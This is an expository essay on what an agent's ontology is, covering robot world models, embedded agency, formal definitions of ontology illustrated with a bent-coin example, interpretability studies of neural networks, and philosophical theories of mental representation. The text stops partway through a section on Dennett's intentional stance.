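# An agent's ontology: how its representation of the world relates to its knowledge

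## Background: agents, world models and the word "ontology"

An agent's ontology is the set of things, properties and distinctions it uses to model the world. An agent here is any system that takes in information and acts in ways that tend to bring about certain outcomes, such as a person, a chess program or a robot. Suppose two robots watch the same room through identical cameras and predict equally well what the cameras will show next. The object robot keeps a list of objects, with a position and a velocity for each. The patch robot divides the image into a grid of small patches. It stores the recent colours of each patch, along with rules for how colours pass from patch to patch. When a red ball rolls behind a sofa, both robots predict that red will reappear at the far end in two seconds. The object robot predicts this because its model still contains the ball, moving out of sight. The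 patch robot registers that red has disappeared from one column of the grid, and uses the last few seconds of colours to predict that red will appear in another column.

The two robots take the world to contain different things. The object robot has an entry for the ball, so it could count the balls in the room. The patch robot has no such entry, although an engineer who already had the concept of a ball could work out from the robot's record where the ball must be. Does the patch robot know that there is a ball behind the sofa? One might say yes, because it has all the information it needs to expect the red to return, or no, because it lacks the concept it would need to represent that fact.

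Engineers have built systems that differ in roughly this way. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that describes a scene in a few "slots", each meant to capture one object, with a model called DINO-WM that describes it in a fixed grid of image patches. Both models predict the results of a sequence of actions, and a planner then picks the sequence whose predicted result is closest to the goal. On a task in which a simulated robot arm moves a cube, the two behaved much alike, and both stayed near their usual success rates when the experimenters changed the colours, the lighting or the camera angle. These models match the imagined robots only loosely, because the experiment measured success at the task rather than accuracy of prediction, both models build on similar features from pretrained vision networks, and random actions already succeed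 at this task 48% of the time. The object model also put the robot arm and the arm's shadow into a single slot, so a model can divide the world into objects differently from the way a person would.

Object models and patch models do not always perform equally well. In *Slot-MPC* (Spieler, Villar-Corrales and Behnke, 2026), using slots instead of patches made the model's internal description 99% smaller. The object-based system also did better at simulated manipulation than the systems without objects that the paper compared it with.

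### Agents inside the world they model

Agent foundations is the theoretical study of what agents are and how they model, reason, decide and pursue goals. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, describes it as an attempt to understand something real by almost entirely mathematical means, and compares it to the theory of computation, which Alan Turing worked out without running experiments. A commenter on the essay disputes the comparison, arguing that computation may be a rare case of an intuitive idea that formalises neatly. The commenter adds that without experiments nobody can tell whether an elegant theory of agents describes any actual agent, and that people and existing AI models are available to test it on. Another reader replied that information theory and much else in science also began with this kind of theoretical thinking. The field is small. Iliad's *Announcing: Agent Foundations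 2026 at CMU* invited applications for a five-day conference of about 35 people in March 2026, with "Abstractions and World Models" among its topics.

Much of this work starts from a complaint about the standard theories of rational choice, which place the agent outside the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold the entire game in his head, and he never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to change. She has no sharply defined input and output channels, is smaller than her environment, and is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her. She can also reason about and alter herself.

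The best-known formal model of an agent like Alexei is Marcus Hutter's AIXI. AIXI considers every environment that a computer could simulate, but no computer could run AIXI itself, so it could not exist in any of those environments. Emmy, by contrast, is smaller than the world, so her model must leave most of it out and use coarse concepts such as tables and chairs, which raises the question of which concepts she uses. Her model also has to include her, which creates another difficulty. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone drawing a map of a road that is still under construction, while the builders look at the map and deliberately build the road differently. No accurate map is possible, because the map helps determine the road.

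*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) formalises Emmy's situation. One of its example worlds is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. The grid can simulate any computer program, so a finite region of cells can be an agent. The world always has greater capacity than such an agent, however large the region. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if the region's behaviour depends on its surroundings only through a fixed set of input cells, it is equivalent to an agent that observes just part of the state of an infinite world. This condition restores the clear boundary between agent and world that Emmy lacks in Demski and Garrabrant's description.

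Whether an agent includes itself in its model of the world can also change what it does. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) study agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Suppose two copies of one program must each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that treats its own choice as separate from the world will defect, but one that models itself as part of the world can cooperate, because it can treat its own choice as evidence about what its copy will choose.

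### Three uses of the word

In philosophy, ontology is the study of what exists. Quine (1948), in *On What There Is*, put its question as "What is there?" and observed that everyone can accept the answer "Everything", which leaves people free to disagree about cases. He then offered a test for what a person who asserts a theory must take to exist. A logician writes "some dogs are white" as

∃x (Dog(x) ∧ White(x)),

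that is, there is some x such that x is a dog and x is white. The letter x is a bound variable, which does the work of the word "something". For the sentence to be true, the things that x ranges over must include some white dogs. They need not include whiteness or doghood as further things. "Some zoological species are cross-fertile" is another matter. Here the variable has to range over species, so whoever asserts the sentence has accepted species as entities, abstract though they are, unless they can find a paraphrase that avoids them. Names carry no commitment of this kind, and a person can deny that Pegasus exists without first granting him some shadowy sort of being.

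Quine stressed that the test shows only what a theory requires to exist and doesn't settle what actually exists. He thought that people should choose an ontology much as they choose a scientific theory, with simplicity as a guide. His illustration resembles the two robots. A person could describe experience as a series of separate sensations, or could speak of a penny and treat many scattered sensations as perceptions of that one object. Speaking of pennies makes the account far simpler, but Quine doubted that anyone could translate every sentence about physical objects into sentences about sensations. He recommended developing both schemes.

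Computer scientists adopted the word so that programs could share knowledge. A knowledge base is a store of statements in a formal language, from which a program can draw conclusions. Two programs can exchange these statements only if they use the terms in the same way. *A Translation Approach to Portable Ontology Specifications* (Gruber, 1993) therefore defined an ontology as "an explicit specification of a conceptualization". In practice, this is a list of terms for kinds of things and relations, with an explanation of each term in ordinary language and axioms that restrict its use. For example, one of Gruber's axioms allows two things to be connected only if both are components and neither is part of the other. A program commits to the ontology if its observable behaviour is consistent with the axioms. Gruber deliberately left open how the program encodes components internally.

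A specification of this sort also determines what can count as data. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in its section *Design Time and Offline Computation*, gives the example of a program that labels a situation "state 57". The number is meaningless until an ontology specifies what holds in that state. The book also describes a robot that treats every physical object as an obstacle. To distinguish people from chairs and coffee mugs, the robot needs different data about the world, which its designers must supply.

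The word's use for that robot is already close to its use in agent foundations, where "an agent's ontology" means the set of concepts with which the agent in fact models the world, whether or not anyone has written them down. Gruber's kind of ontology is a document, and its authors can look up what is in it. The object robot may have learned its objects from video and have no vocabulary at all, in which case its ontology is a fact about the robot that an observer could get wrong. Theorists disagree about what that fact consists in. Quine's test does not settle the matter by itself, because it applies to sentences, and a grid of colours contains none.

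### A coin of unknown bias

An agent's concepts are part of its world model, which is whatever in the agent allows it to predict the world, including the results of actions. *World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), reports that researchers on reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards, often use the term for just a learned rule for how the environment's state changes, together with a predictor of rewards, while others mean a general simulator that can also answer questions about what would have happened. *World model*, a reference entry on agent foundations, adds that an agent typically could not hold a perfect copy of its world, so a useful definition has to allow a model to be wrong to some degree.

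A small world model is enough to introduce the remaining terms. An agent bets on the tosses of a bent coin. The coin's bias b, the probability that it lands heads, is either 3/4 or 1/4, and the agent initially gives each value a probability of 1/2. The outcomes of the tosses are observables, variables whose values an agent can measure or be told. The bias is a latent variable, one that the agent never observes but that its model includes to explain the observables. The whole model is a generative model, a probability model of how latent variables give rise to observables. In this one, chance first fixes the bias, and the coin then lands heads with probability b on each toss.

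Before any toss, the probability of heads is ½ × ¾ + ½ × ¼ = ½. Suppose the first toss lands heads. By Bayes' rule the probability that b is 3/4 rises to (½ × ¾) / ½ = ¾, and the probability that the next toss lands heads becomes ¾ × ¾ + ¼ × ¼ = 5/8. At even odds the agent should now bet on heads. Zidan and colleagues write a world model in general as

p(s′, o′, r | s, a),

the probability of the next state s′, the next observation o′ and the reward r, given the present state s and the action a. For the bettor, o′ is a toss, a is a bet, r is the winnings, and s is what the agent has so far learned about the bias.

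The agent could also do without the bias. Let d be the number of heads so far minus the number of tails. A little algebra shows that the probability of heads on the next toss is always

(¾ × 3^d + ¼) / (3^d + 1),

which for d = 1 gives 5/8 again. An agent that stored only d and this formula would make the same predictions as the first bettor after every possible run of tosses, though no variable in its model stands, on the face of it, for a property of the coin. The two bettors are in the position of the two robots. Whether the number d represents the bias anyway depends on what it takes for an internal state to represent something.

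Entropy measures how uncertain a variable is. It is the average number of bits needed to specify the variable's value, and for a variable X that takes each value x with probability p(x) the formula is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

The first toss is equally likely to land either way, so its entropy is 1 bit. For an agent that already knew the bias, the entropy of the toss would be −¾ log₂ ¾ − ¼ log₂ ¼, or about 0.81 bits. (A fraction of a bit makes sense as an average, when an efficient code records many tosses together.)

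Mutual information is the number of bits by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another, on average. Between the toss X and the bias B it is

I(X; B) = H(X) − H(X | B) ≈ 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits,

where H(X | B) is the average entropy of the toss once the bias is known. The quantity is the same in both directions: one toss removes about 0.19 bits of the agent's initial 1 bit of uncertainty about the bias. One toss also carries a little information about the next, roughly 0.05 bits, but none at all for an agent that knows the bias.

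What does an agent's ontology consist of? When does something inside the agent represent a ball or a bias, and what more does it take for the agent to know about it? Must a capable agent have a world model? When do one agent's concepts translate into another's? What happens to an agent's goals and knowledge when its concepts change? For a neural network, there is also the practical question of how much of its concepts and knowledge anyone can read from its internals.

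## What an agent's ontology consists of

The two bettors make identical predictions about the bent coin, although one stores a belief about its bias and the other stores only a running count. Whether their ontologies differ depends on the definition of "ontology". At least five definitions are in use, and they give different results even for a light sensor.

### Five definitions

The simplest definition treats an ontology as a set of categories. *Ontology*, a reference entry on LessWrong, a forum where researchers discuss agent foundations, defines it as a collection of sets of possible objects. Alice's category of chairs is the set of everything, actual or possible, that she would count as a chair. Bob's is a very similar set, so when she mentions a chair he knows roughly what to expect. Both collections must also be fairly sparse, because if Alice and Bob each had astronomically many overlapping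 sets, seeing the same few chairs would not lead them to the same category. An ontology can also include properties, relations and events. The definition doesn't depend on how Alice stores her categories, so two agents with very different internal structures can share an ontology.

A definition by mapping treats the ontology as a function m that assigns to each of the agent's internal symbols s the set m(s) of situations in the world that s stands for. It is difficult to say what determines m, and Daniel C, in *Towards building blocks of ontologies*, avoids the question by defining meaning in terms of sensory histories instead. If the agent computes an internal value x from its sensory history by a function f, then the pair (f, x) means the set of all histories a for which f(a) = x. The pair includes f because an observer cannot interpret a neuron's activation of, say, 0.7 without knowing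 how the network computed it. Alfred Harwood, in the same dialogue, doubts that sensory histories are enough to determine meaning, because two people may hear exactly the same speech and only the one who knows the language will understand it.

A comment on *Deconfusing ontology in AI alignment*, an essay sceptical of the notion of ontology, gives two more definitions. The first applies to a Solomonoff inductor, an idealised predictor whose hypotheses are computer programs that reproduce its observations, with more weight on shorter programs. It defines a hypothesis's ontology as the variables and functions inside the program. For the object robot, these might include a variable for the ball's position and a function behind(x, y).

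The commenter credits this idea to some combination of Abram Demski and the philosopher Steve Petersen. Petersen's *Toward an Algorithmic Metaphysics* gives exact conditions for being a composite object in a toy world, a circle of cells that are each black or white. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints the stretch of cells x. The stretch is an object if

- K(x) is less than the length of a program that simply lists the cells;
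- no way of cutting x into pieces yields pieces whose K values add up to K(x) or less; and
- no longer stretch containing x has a K value as low as K(x).

A run of 10,000 black cells amid disorder qualifies, but its left half doesn't, because a program for the whole run is about as short as a program for the half. If the binary digits of π fill the cells next to the run, the run and the digits together are easy to compress, but they fail the second condition because describing them separately takes no more length than describing them jointly. Petersen is trying to determine what exists in the toy world, but the same conditions could serve as an account of what a predictor of that world would posit.

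The comment's other example is a Bayesian learner with a generative model. Its ontology consists of the model's latent variables and their relations to the sensory data and to one another. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives an earlier and fully explicit version, and uses "model" and "ontology" as synonyms. Each model has a finite number n of hidden states. For each action, an n × n matrix gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. Another matrix gives the probability of each observation in each state. In de Blanc's example, the agent believes it is in a corridor of four places, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The agent's ontology distinguishes the two middle places even though they look the same.

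Statisticians have long worried about treating latent variables as real. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes Brian Everitt's complaint that investigators name the factors in their models and then suppose that these factors have a reality of their own. This complaint doesn't bear on the definition of an agent's ontology, because an ontology can contain things that don't exist. Daniel C raises a more relevant difficulty. The word "behind" applies to any two objects, including objects the agent hasn't thought of yet, whereas a variable in a Bayesian network gets its meaning from its links to the particular variables already there. Programs handle this better because a function such as behind(x, y) can take new arguments.

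The commenter thinks that both examples obscure the main point, which is that ontology is "mostly about how an agent factors its models/cognition". To factor a model is to build it out of parts that do separate jobs. With two tosses of the bent coin, the joint probability splits into

p(b, x₁, x₂) = p(b) p(x₁ | b) p(x₂ | b).

One part of the model holds the agent's beliefs about the coin. The model uses another part twice, and that part holds the rule that leads from a bias to a toss. On this definition, the ontology is the list of parts and their connections. Programs have a similar structure. *Abstraction as a generalization of algorithmic Markov* describes how short programs that compute some strings from others can play the role that conditional probabilities play in a Bayesian network.

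### Ontology and belief

An agent's ontology is a pair (Ω, V), where Ω is the set of states of the world that the agent can consider and V is a set of variables, each of which assigns a value to every state in Ω. A category is a variable with only two values, yes and no. The ontology differs from the agent's belief, which is a probability distribution P over Ω.

A textbook chapter, *Reasoning with Uncertainty*, describes three people and a die. Alice sees the die land on six and tells Bob only that the number is even, while Chris knows nothing about the outcome. All three have the same sample space, Ω = {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6}, and the same variables, such as the number itself and whether it is even. Alice's probability for a six is 1, Bob's is 1/3 and Chris's is 1/6. Chris could come to agree with Alice by looking at the die, without needing a new concept. *Ontology identification* describes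 a more extreme case, a version of AIXI whose hypotheses are all universes of classical atoms. It could have any degree of uncertainty about where the atoms are, but no observation could make it believe in a universe without them.

Agents can also make the same predictions with different ontologies. For example, two agents might use different models of two tosses of the bent coin. The bias model has the states b = 3/4 and b = 1/4, as before. The copying model has the states m = heads and m = tails, and in it the first toss always shows m and the second matches m with probability 5/8. Each model gives each of its two states a probability of 1/2.

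| Model | State | Chance of heads, first toss | Chance of heads, second toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | b = 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Bias | b = 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Copying | m = heads | 1 | 5/8 |
| Copying | m = tails | 0 | 3/8 |

The bias model gives two heads a probability of ½ × ¾ × ¾ + ½ × ¼ × ¼ = 5/16. The copying model gives ½ × 1 × 5/8 + ½ × 0 × 3/8, which is also 5/16. Both give heads followed by tails a probability of 3/16, and by symmetry they agree on the other two outcomes. After a first toss of heads, an agent with the bias model is 75% confident that b is 3/4, while an agent with the copying model is certain that m is heads. Both agents then assign probability 5/8 to heads on the next toss, although their beliefs are about different variables.

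Rivals of this sort always exist. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents who assign the same probabilities to a pair of observables, each using a latent variable that makes the observables independent. They point out that the first observable can itself serve as the latent variable, and m is an example. Their main theorem concerns when one agent's latent variable must be a function of the other's, but the example alone shows that agents who make the same predictions can have different ontologies.

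The line between ontology and belief depends on how one defines Ω. In de Blanc's example, the agent discovers that the corridor has five places. He treats this as a change of model, distinct from uncertainty about where in the corridor the agent is, but he also suggests that one might drop the distinction. A designer could build one large model with nine states, four for the short corridor and five for the long one. An agent that starts at the left end and gives each corridor a probability of 1/2 will then assign probability 1/2 to seeing the right-hand end after three steps. In this model, discovering that the corridor has five places is an ordinary change of belief.

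*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* (2024) calls coming to believe in one particular entity, such as a dog called Fido, an "ontic shift", and coming to accept or reject a whole class of entities an "ontological shift". Under the formal definition, however, a person who decides that there are no dogs but still understands what a dog would be has only moved probability from some states to others. Their ontology changes if they lose the concept or gain a new one.

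### Four test cases

Another commenter on *Deconfusing ontology in AI alignment* holds that even a light sensor has an ontology. The sensor distinguishes one thing from another by setting its output voltage high when the light exceeds a threshold and low otherwise. The commenter is right under the definitions based on categories and mappings, because the sensor has two categories and a high voltage maps to all the situations brighter than the threshold. The sensor has no ontology under the program and latent-variable definitions, because it predicts nothing and has no model to factor. The commenter concludes that people may be confused mainly about how complex an ontology they can ascribe to a system. That seems fair, but a definition that includes the sensor can't by itself separate systems that model the world from systems that only react to it.

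A bettor could predict coin tosses with a lookup table that lists the probability of heads on the next toss after every possible run of up to ten tosses, which takes 2,047 rows. Rows with the same running count d of heads minus tails have equal entries, so the rows fall into 21 groups. An observer can therefore describe the table as sorting runs into 21 categories, and Daniel C's mapping yields the same 21 sets. Yet no part of the table stands for d or for the bias. Viewed as a program, the table has one variable, the run so far, and a long list of constants. It has no latent variables, and its only parts are the separate rows. Correcting one row leaves the other 2,046 unchanged, whereas a single correction to the bias model's rule for tosses would change its predictions generally.

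The table also shows that the program definition is ambiguous, because "program" could mean the shortest program for the agent's predictions or the one the agent actually runs. A short program for generating all 2,047 entries would use something like d and the formula for the next toss. If the agent's ontology consisted of the variables in that program, the table would have the same ontology as the bettor that keeps a count. We can distinguish them only by the programs they actually run.

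The definitions split differently over the bias model and the copying model. After one toss, each model is in one of two conditions, depending on whether the coin landed heads, so Daniel C's mapping gives the same sets of histories for both. Under the program and latent-variable definitions, the ontologies are different. They are also different under the definition by categories, provided that it allows categories of things the agent never observes directly, such as coins that favour heads. Factoring shows why the difference could matter when an agent meets new observables, even if the models agree about earlier ones. The bias model applies one rule to every toss, so it extends to a third toss without any new part, while the copying model needs a further rule. If the mint announces that b is 3/4, an agent can add this information to the bias model by setting one variable, but the copying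 model has no variable for it.

The program definition is easy to apply to a trained neural network, but the result is useless. The variables are the activations, perhaps millions of them, and the functions are mostly additions and multiplications. We can't learn from this whether the network has a concept of a ball. To apply the other definitions, someone must first find the relevant categories, symbols, latent variables or parts, which aren't labeled in the network.

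Researchers have nonetheless found such structure. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes a network trained to tell whether exactly one of two pairs of objects is matched. Inspecting its weights doesn't show whether the network first works out if each pair matches, but a learned change of coordinates can turn its activations into variables that behave as that algorithm requires. *Asking without Telling* (2020) extracted stable categories from the language models BERT and ELMo without supplying the labels, including one that separates names of people from other names. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers in the 1990s grouped the internal states of networks that read a sentence step by step, and described the networks as moving between a finite number of states. In all this work, the researchers decided beforehand what form an ontology would take, and a different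 choice might have produced a different ontology.

### The two-phase picture and its critics

*Deconfusing ontology in AI alignment* turns this difficulty into a case against the notion. Its author suspects that talk of ontologies presupposes "biphasic cognition". In an abstraction phase, the mind expresses its input in terms of its concepts. In a reasoning phase, it combines the result with its beliefs and values and selects an action. If F is the whole system, O the ontology and R the reasoner, then for every input x

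F(x) = R(O(x)).

The essay distinguishes two readings. On the loose reading, there need only be some O and R that together have the same overall effect as F. On the strict reading, the chain of basic operations by which the system really computes F must contain a point where O ends and R begins. On both readings, R must correspond, parameter for parameter, to a process of symbolic reasoning such as a Bayesian network, but the essay places no conditions on O.

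It then argues that the picture may be false of people, because the evidence for it is largely introspective and neuroscientists don't know where or how conscious thought occurs. Philosophers of mind have had a related dispute about the view that cognition sits between perception, which supplies its input, and action, which is its output. Susan Hurley named this view the "Classical Sandwich", according to Nanay's *Perception, cognition, action*. Hurley (2001), in *Perception and Action*, rejects the assumption that causes run only from perception to action. Rodney Brooks built robots whose internal structures link sensing directly to acting, a design that LibreTexts' *Horizontal Layers of Control* contrasts with the sandwich. Nanay adds that higher-level processes influence even the earliest stages of perception, though how high up these influences begin is debated.

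Such influences count against a sharp distinction between sorting and reasoning, but they are a much smaller problem for the latent-variable definition. If an agent has a generative model, its expectations can affect how it interprets a blurred patch of colour, and we can still describe its latent variables.

According to the essay, there is little evidence that the two phases would emerge in neural networks without a designer. Some engineers train a world model separately and then train an agent to use it, but they impose the separation themselves. An image classifier builds more and more abstract features from one layer to the next. The essay suggests that the later layers more likely continue this filtering than switch to inference on a completed set of features. Abstractions would then be scattered throughout the computation, with no single place to find an ontology.

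The essay also raises the opposite concern, that a network may have many decompositions into an ontology and a reasoner, and that strong enough mathematics could find an O and an R for any system. The loose reading comes close to allowing this, because any system with finitely many inputs qualifies, including the lookup table. O can pass the input along unchanged, and R can be a Bayesian network with one input variable, one output variable and a table that gives probability 1 to F's output for each input.

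Later work on neural networks confirms both fears. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network, with two layers of three neurons between input and output, to report whether exactly one of two inputs is on. A system could do this by checking for "at least one" and "both", or by checking for "only the first" and "only the second". They found 85 parts of the network that could each do the whole job alone, and an average of about 536 consistent ways to read the neurons in each part as logic gates. Larger networks had more readings, and no network in their experiments on size had exactly one reading.

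Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a more general result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. An investigator can match a network's internal states to the variables of an algorithm, then test the match by changing a state and checking that the output changes as the algorithm requires. If the investigator may use any mapping, however complicated, then under fairly weak assumptions any network matches any algorithm. Sutter and colleagues obtained perfect matches even for language models with random, untrained weights, on a task that requires working out which of two people a sentence refers to. Allowing only linear mappings avoids this problem, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is growing evidence that they store some of it in other ways.

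The commenters on the essay did not defend the two-phase picture as a theory of minds. The one who proposed definitions based on programs and latent variables liked the picture as a simplified model but said it wasn't what they usually had in mind. Another replied that an incomplete theory is acceptable if one keeps track of what it omits. This commenter added that alignment researchers are often talking about powerful future systems, which many of them expect to have world models, though the commenter acknowledged that this expectation is heavily debated. The reply about future systems does not defend claims about existing networks. The reply about programs and latent variables is stronger because neither definition needs a point at which sorting stops and reasoning starts.

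These replies do not answer the objection from many ontologies, because a single network can support many sets of latent variables as easily as many cuts between phases. Some choices are still better supported than others. Sutter and colleagues found that the mapping needed for a perfect match became simpler as training went on, which suggests that training creates structure in the network that was previously only in the investigator's mapping. Méloux and colleagues found that the number of readings fell as they increased the number of logic gates a network was trained on at once from one to four. Fewer rival descriptions seem to fit a system that must use the same parts for many purposes, although these networks are very small.

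An agent also need not have exactly one ontology. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* points out that people do not. Harwood gives the example of someone who has learned modern physics but, when moving a chair to another room, uses the old intuition that things move when shoved, not relativity. To describe such a person's ontology, one has to specify what they are doing at the time. For a neural network, one must also specify which mappings from its activations to variables are allowed.

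## When an internal state represents something

A tree usually adds one ring to its trunk each year, so a forester who counts twelve rings in a stump can conclude that the tree lived for twelve years. But in a very bad year, a tree may grow too little to add a ring. If the tree was thirteen years old, the forester is mistaken, but it is much less clear that the rings are. Thirteen years of weather produced them, and they would be the same if nobody had ever used rings to tell a tree's age.

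The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* uses tree rings to introduce the idea that an effect can mean its cause. In this sense, smoke means fire and spots mean measles. Meaning of this kind can't be false, because if there was no fire, the smoke didn't mean that there was one. But the sentence "Colleen has measles" means the same thing whether or not Colleen is ill, and beliefs likewise keep their content when they are false. Many philosophers therefore hold that a state R represents that C only if R could occur, with the same content, when C is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) associates this requirement especially with Paul Grice.

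Correlation alone isn't enough for an internal state to represent something. A detector that lights up whenever a ball is present carries the same mutual information about the ball as one that lights up whenever the ball is absent, because swapping the labels of a variable's values doesn't change mutual information. We can call a flash an error only if we already know which state of the detector stands for which condition. An account of representation has to explain what determines this, and why some states have content when tree rings, which correlate with a tree's age, apparently have none.

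### Information

Fred Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) starts from information and adds a period of learning to make room for error. In outline, the argument is:

1. A state R carries the information that C if C is the case and, given fixed background conditions, the probability of C given R is 1.
2. While a creature is learning, a teacher makes sure that R comes to occur only when C is the case.
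3. R's content is the information it carries when the learning ends.
4. Later, something else may cause R when C is false. R keeps its content, so it is then false.

Jerry Fodor objected to step 3 in 1984. Suppose a child learns to recognise dogs, and R is the state that dogs cause. The day after the lessons end, the child sees a fox in poor light and R occurs. This ought to count as mistaking a fox for a dog. But a fox in the same light would have caused R a day earlier too, so we could equally say that the child had learned to recognise dogs-or-foxes and has now recognised one correctly. The same reasoning turns any apparent error into a truth. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Appealing to the teacher's intention to teach "dog" doesn't solve it, because that intention also has content, which is what the theory was supposed to explain.

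Fodor's remedy was an asymmetry between causes. Foxes cause R only because dogs do, so if dogs stopped causing R, foxes would stop too, but dogs could go on causing R if foxes did not. This explains why R represents dogs and not foxes, but it does not rule out an electrode in the brain, which could set off the same neurons whether or not dogs ever did. Dretske appealed instead to functions. The height of a column of mercury depends on both temperature and air pressure, so the same column could serve as a thermometer or a pressure gauge. Its function determines which of the two it measures, and therefore when its reading is wrong. This seems the better reply, although it gives up on explaining content through information alone.

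On the information-based view, the main evidence that R represents C is how well an observer can predict C from R. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that Dretske's kind of information can never be false, so simply equating it with representation would make it impossible for a representation to be wrong. Looser notions of information need not rule out error.

### Functions

Dretske proposed in 1986 that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. He applied the idea to ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets line up with the Earth's magnetic field and steer the bacteria down into sediment with little oxygen, where they can live. A bar magnet held nearby can steer them up into oxygen-rich water, where they die. In that case the magnets misrepresent if their function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction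 of the local magnetic field. Natural selection favoured bacteria whose magnets did both, so selection alone does not settle which function the magnets have.

Ruth Millikan tries to settle such cases by looking at how a creature uses the state:

1. A representation passes from a mechanism that produces it to a mechanism that uses it, and selection or learning has fitted the two to work together.
2. The mechanism that uses it has a function, which is the effect that led to the survival of mechanisms of its kind.
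3. On the past occasions that explain this survival, the states matched conditions in the world according to some rule.
4. A state's content is the condition that the rule pairs with it, and the state is false if it occurs without that condition.

In the honeybee's dance, for example, the length and direction of the straight run correspond to the distance and direction of nectar, and other bees fly accordingly. A dance that sends them to an empty field is false. The match does not have to be reliable. A beaver's warning slap on the water can mean danger even if most slaps are false alarms, provided that diving for cover in response has saved enough beavers.

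Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu raises a problem for step 4. The kimu are colour-blind creatures until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red triggers. These kimu enjoy the state, so they climb the nearest hill each morning to see the red sunrise. This happens to keep them away from predators called snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are no snorf about, because only the match between the state and the absence of snorf explains why the kimu survived. Yet a kimu might never have seen a snorf, and it would eagerly join a crowd of them if someone planted a red flag in their midst.

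Millikan accepts the result. She argues that what a state represents can differ from what causes it, since otherwise no tortoise could think of something as food, because being nutritious is invisible. Karen Neander instead proposes that a perceptual state represents whatever selection shaped the perceptual system to respond to. That is red for the kimu, and something small, dark and moving for a frog that snaps at flies. On Millikan's theory, the frog's state represents "frog food". Neander's contents fit the way scientists explain vision, but they have the drawback that a frog that swallows a small dark pellet has made no perceptual mistake.

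Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) combines functions with several kinds of relation to the world. On this view, representations are internal entities that stand in exploitable relations to the world, such as correlation, and that interact in internal processes which serve some task. The system must achieve the task's outcome robustly, across a range of inputs and conditions. The outcome must also have been stabilised by natural selection, by learning from feedback, or by its contribution to keeping the organism alive. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes does not behave robustly enough, though one that also closes them when the light changes just qualifies.

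All of these theories make content depend on history, and the hardest case for them is Swampman, an exact physical duplicate of the philosopher Donald Davidson that forms by chance when particles collide in a swamp. Nobody could tell the two apart, but Swampman has no evolutionary past and has never learned anything. If content requires a history of evolution or learning, he has no beliefs and his words mean nothing.

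Millikan and Neander reply that the intuition is wrong, as it would have been wrong in 1700 to think that there could be water without H₂O. According to Calder and Lee's review of Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea accepts that Swampman's unconscious internal states lack content at first, but holds that they acquire it as he learns and survives. In agent foundations, Demski's *Teleosemantics & Swampman* considers counting a thing as optimised if the hypothesis that it is optimised predicts its features well, whatever its history. Swampman's thoughts then have meaning, but so do gas particles that happen to drift into the shape "1+1=2". Shea's reply seems the best of these, because it leaves Swampman's states without content only briefly and doesn't extend meaning to the gas.

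Evidence that a state represents something because of its function must include the system's history, which examining the system at a single moment can't provide. An investigator would want to know what selection, training or design rewarded, and which match between the state and the world explains the reward.

### Mirrored structure

A map represents a town partly because distances on the paper correspond to distances between buildings. Structural accounts apply this idea to internal states:

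1. The internal states a, b and so on stand in some relation R to one another.
2. A mapping f pairs them with things in the world that stand in a relation R\*, so that R(a, b) holds if and only if R\*(f(a), f(b)) holds.
3. The system relies on R when it performs its task.
4. Each state then represents the thing that f pairs with it, and the arrangement of the states represents how those things are related.

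According to Artiga (2026), such accounts are meant to answer philosophers who want to eliminate representations from cognitive science. If a process depends on internal structure that mirrors the world, a sceptic can't easily explain it without mentioning representation.

Step 2 is too easy to satisfy. With enough internal states and a free choice of f and R, we can find internal states that mirror almost anything, much as Sutter and colleagues could match any network to any algorithm. Resemblance also doesn't determine which thing is represented. A photograph of Judy looks just as much like her identical twin Trudy, but it is a picture of Judy because she was in front of the camera. And if representation required a perfect match, a representation could never be wrong, because a map that didn't match the town would not be a map of it.

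The best reply relies on step 3. Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, distinguishes the ways a medium can vary from the variations that a system's operations are sensitive to, and we can always add more ways for the medium to vary without adding operations that exploit them. This rules out most structures that mirror something only by accident. A map can be wrong only if something besides resemblance also determines what it represents. A robot's floor plan might fit two identical flats, but it represents the one that the robot surveyed and now uses the plan to cross. If somebody moves a wall there, the plan is wrong. The structural account must therefore also appeal to causes or functions, and Shea counts both mirrored structure and correlation as relations that a system can exploit. The natural test is to change one internal relation and check whether behaviour changes as the mapping predicts.

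### Interpreters, and robots without maps

Daniel Dennett's account of representation starts from an observer trying to predict what a system will do. The observer takes the "intentional stance" by treating the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. If this predicts its behaviour well, and simpler methods do not, then on Dennett's view the system has those beliefs, and there is no further fact about whether it really has them. Swampman would therefore have beliefs as soon as he exists, because his behaviour can be predicted this way. The observer can attribute beliefs to a system without finding a separate internal state for each one.

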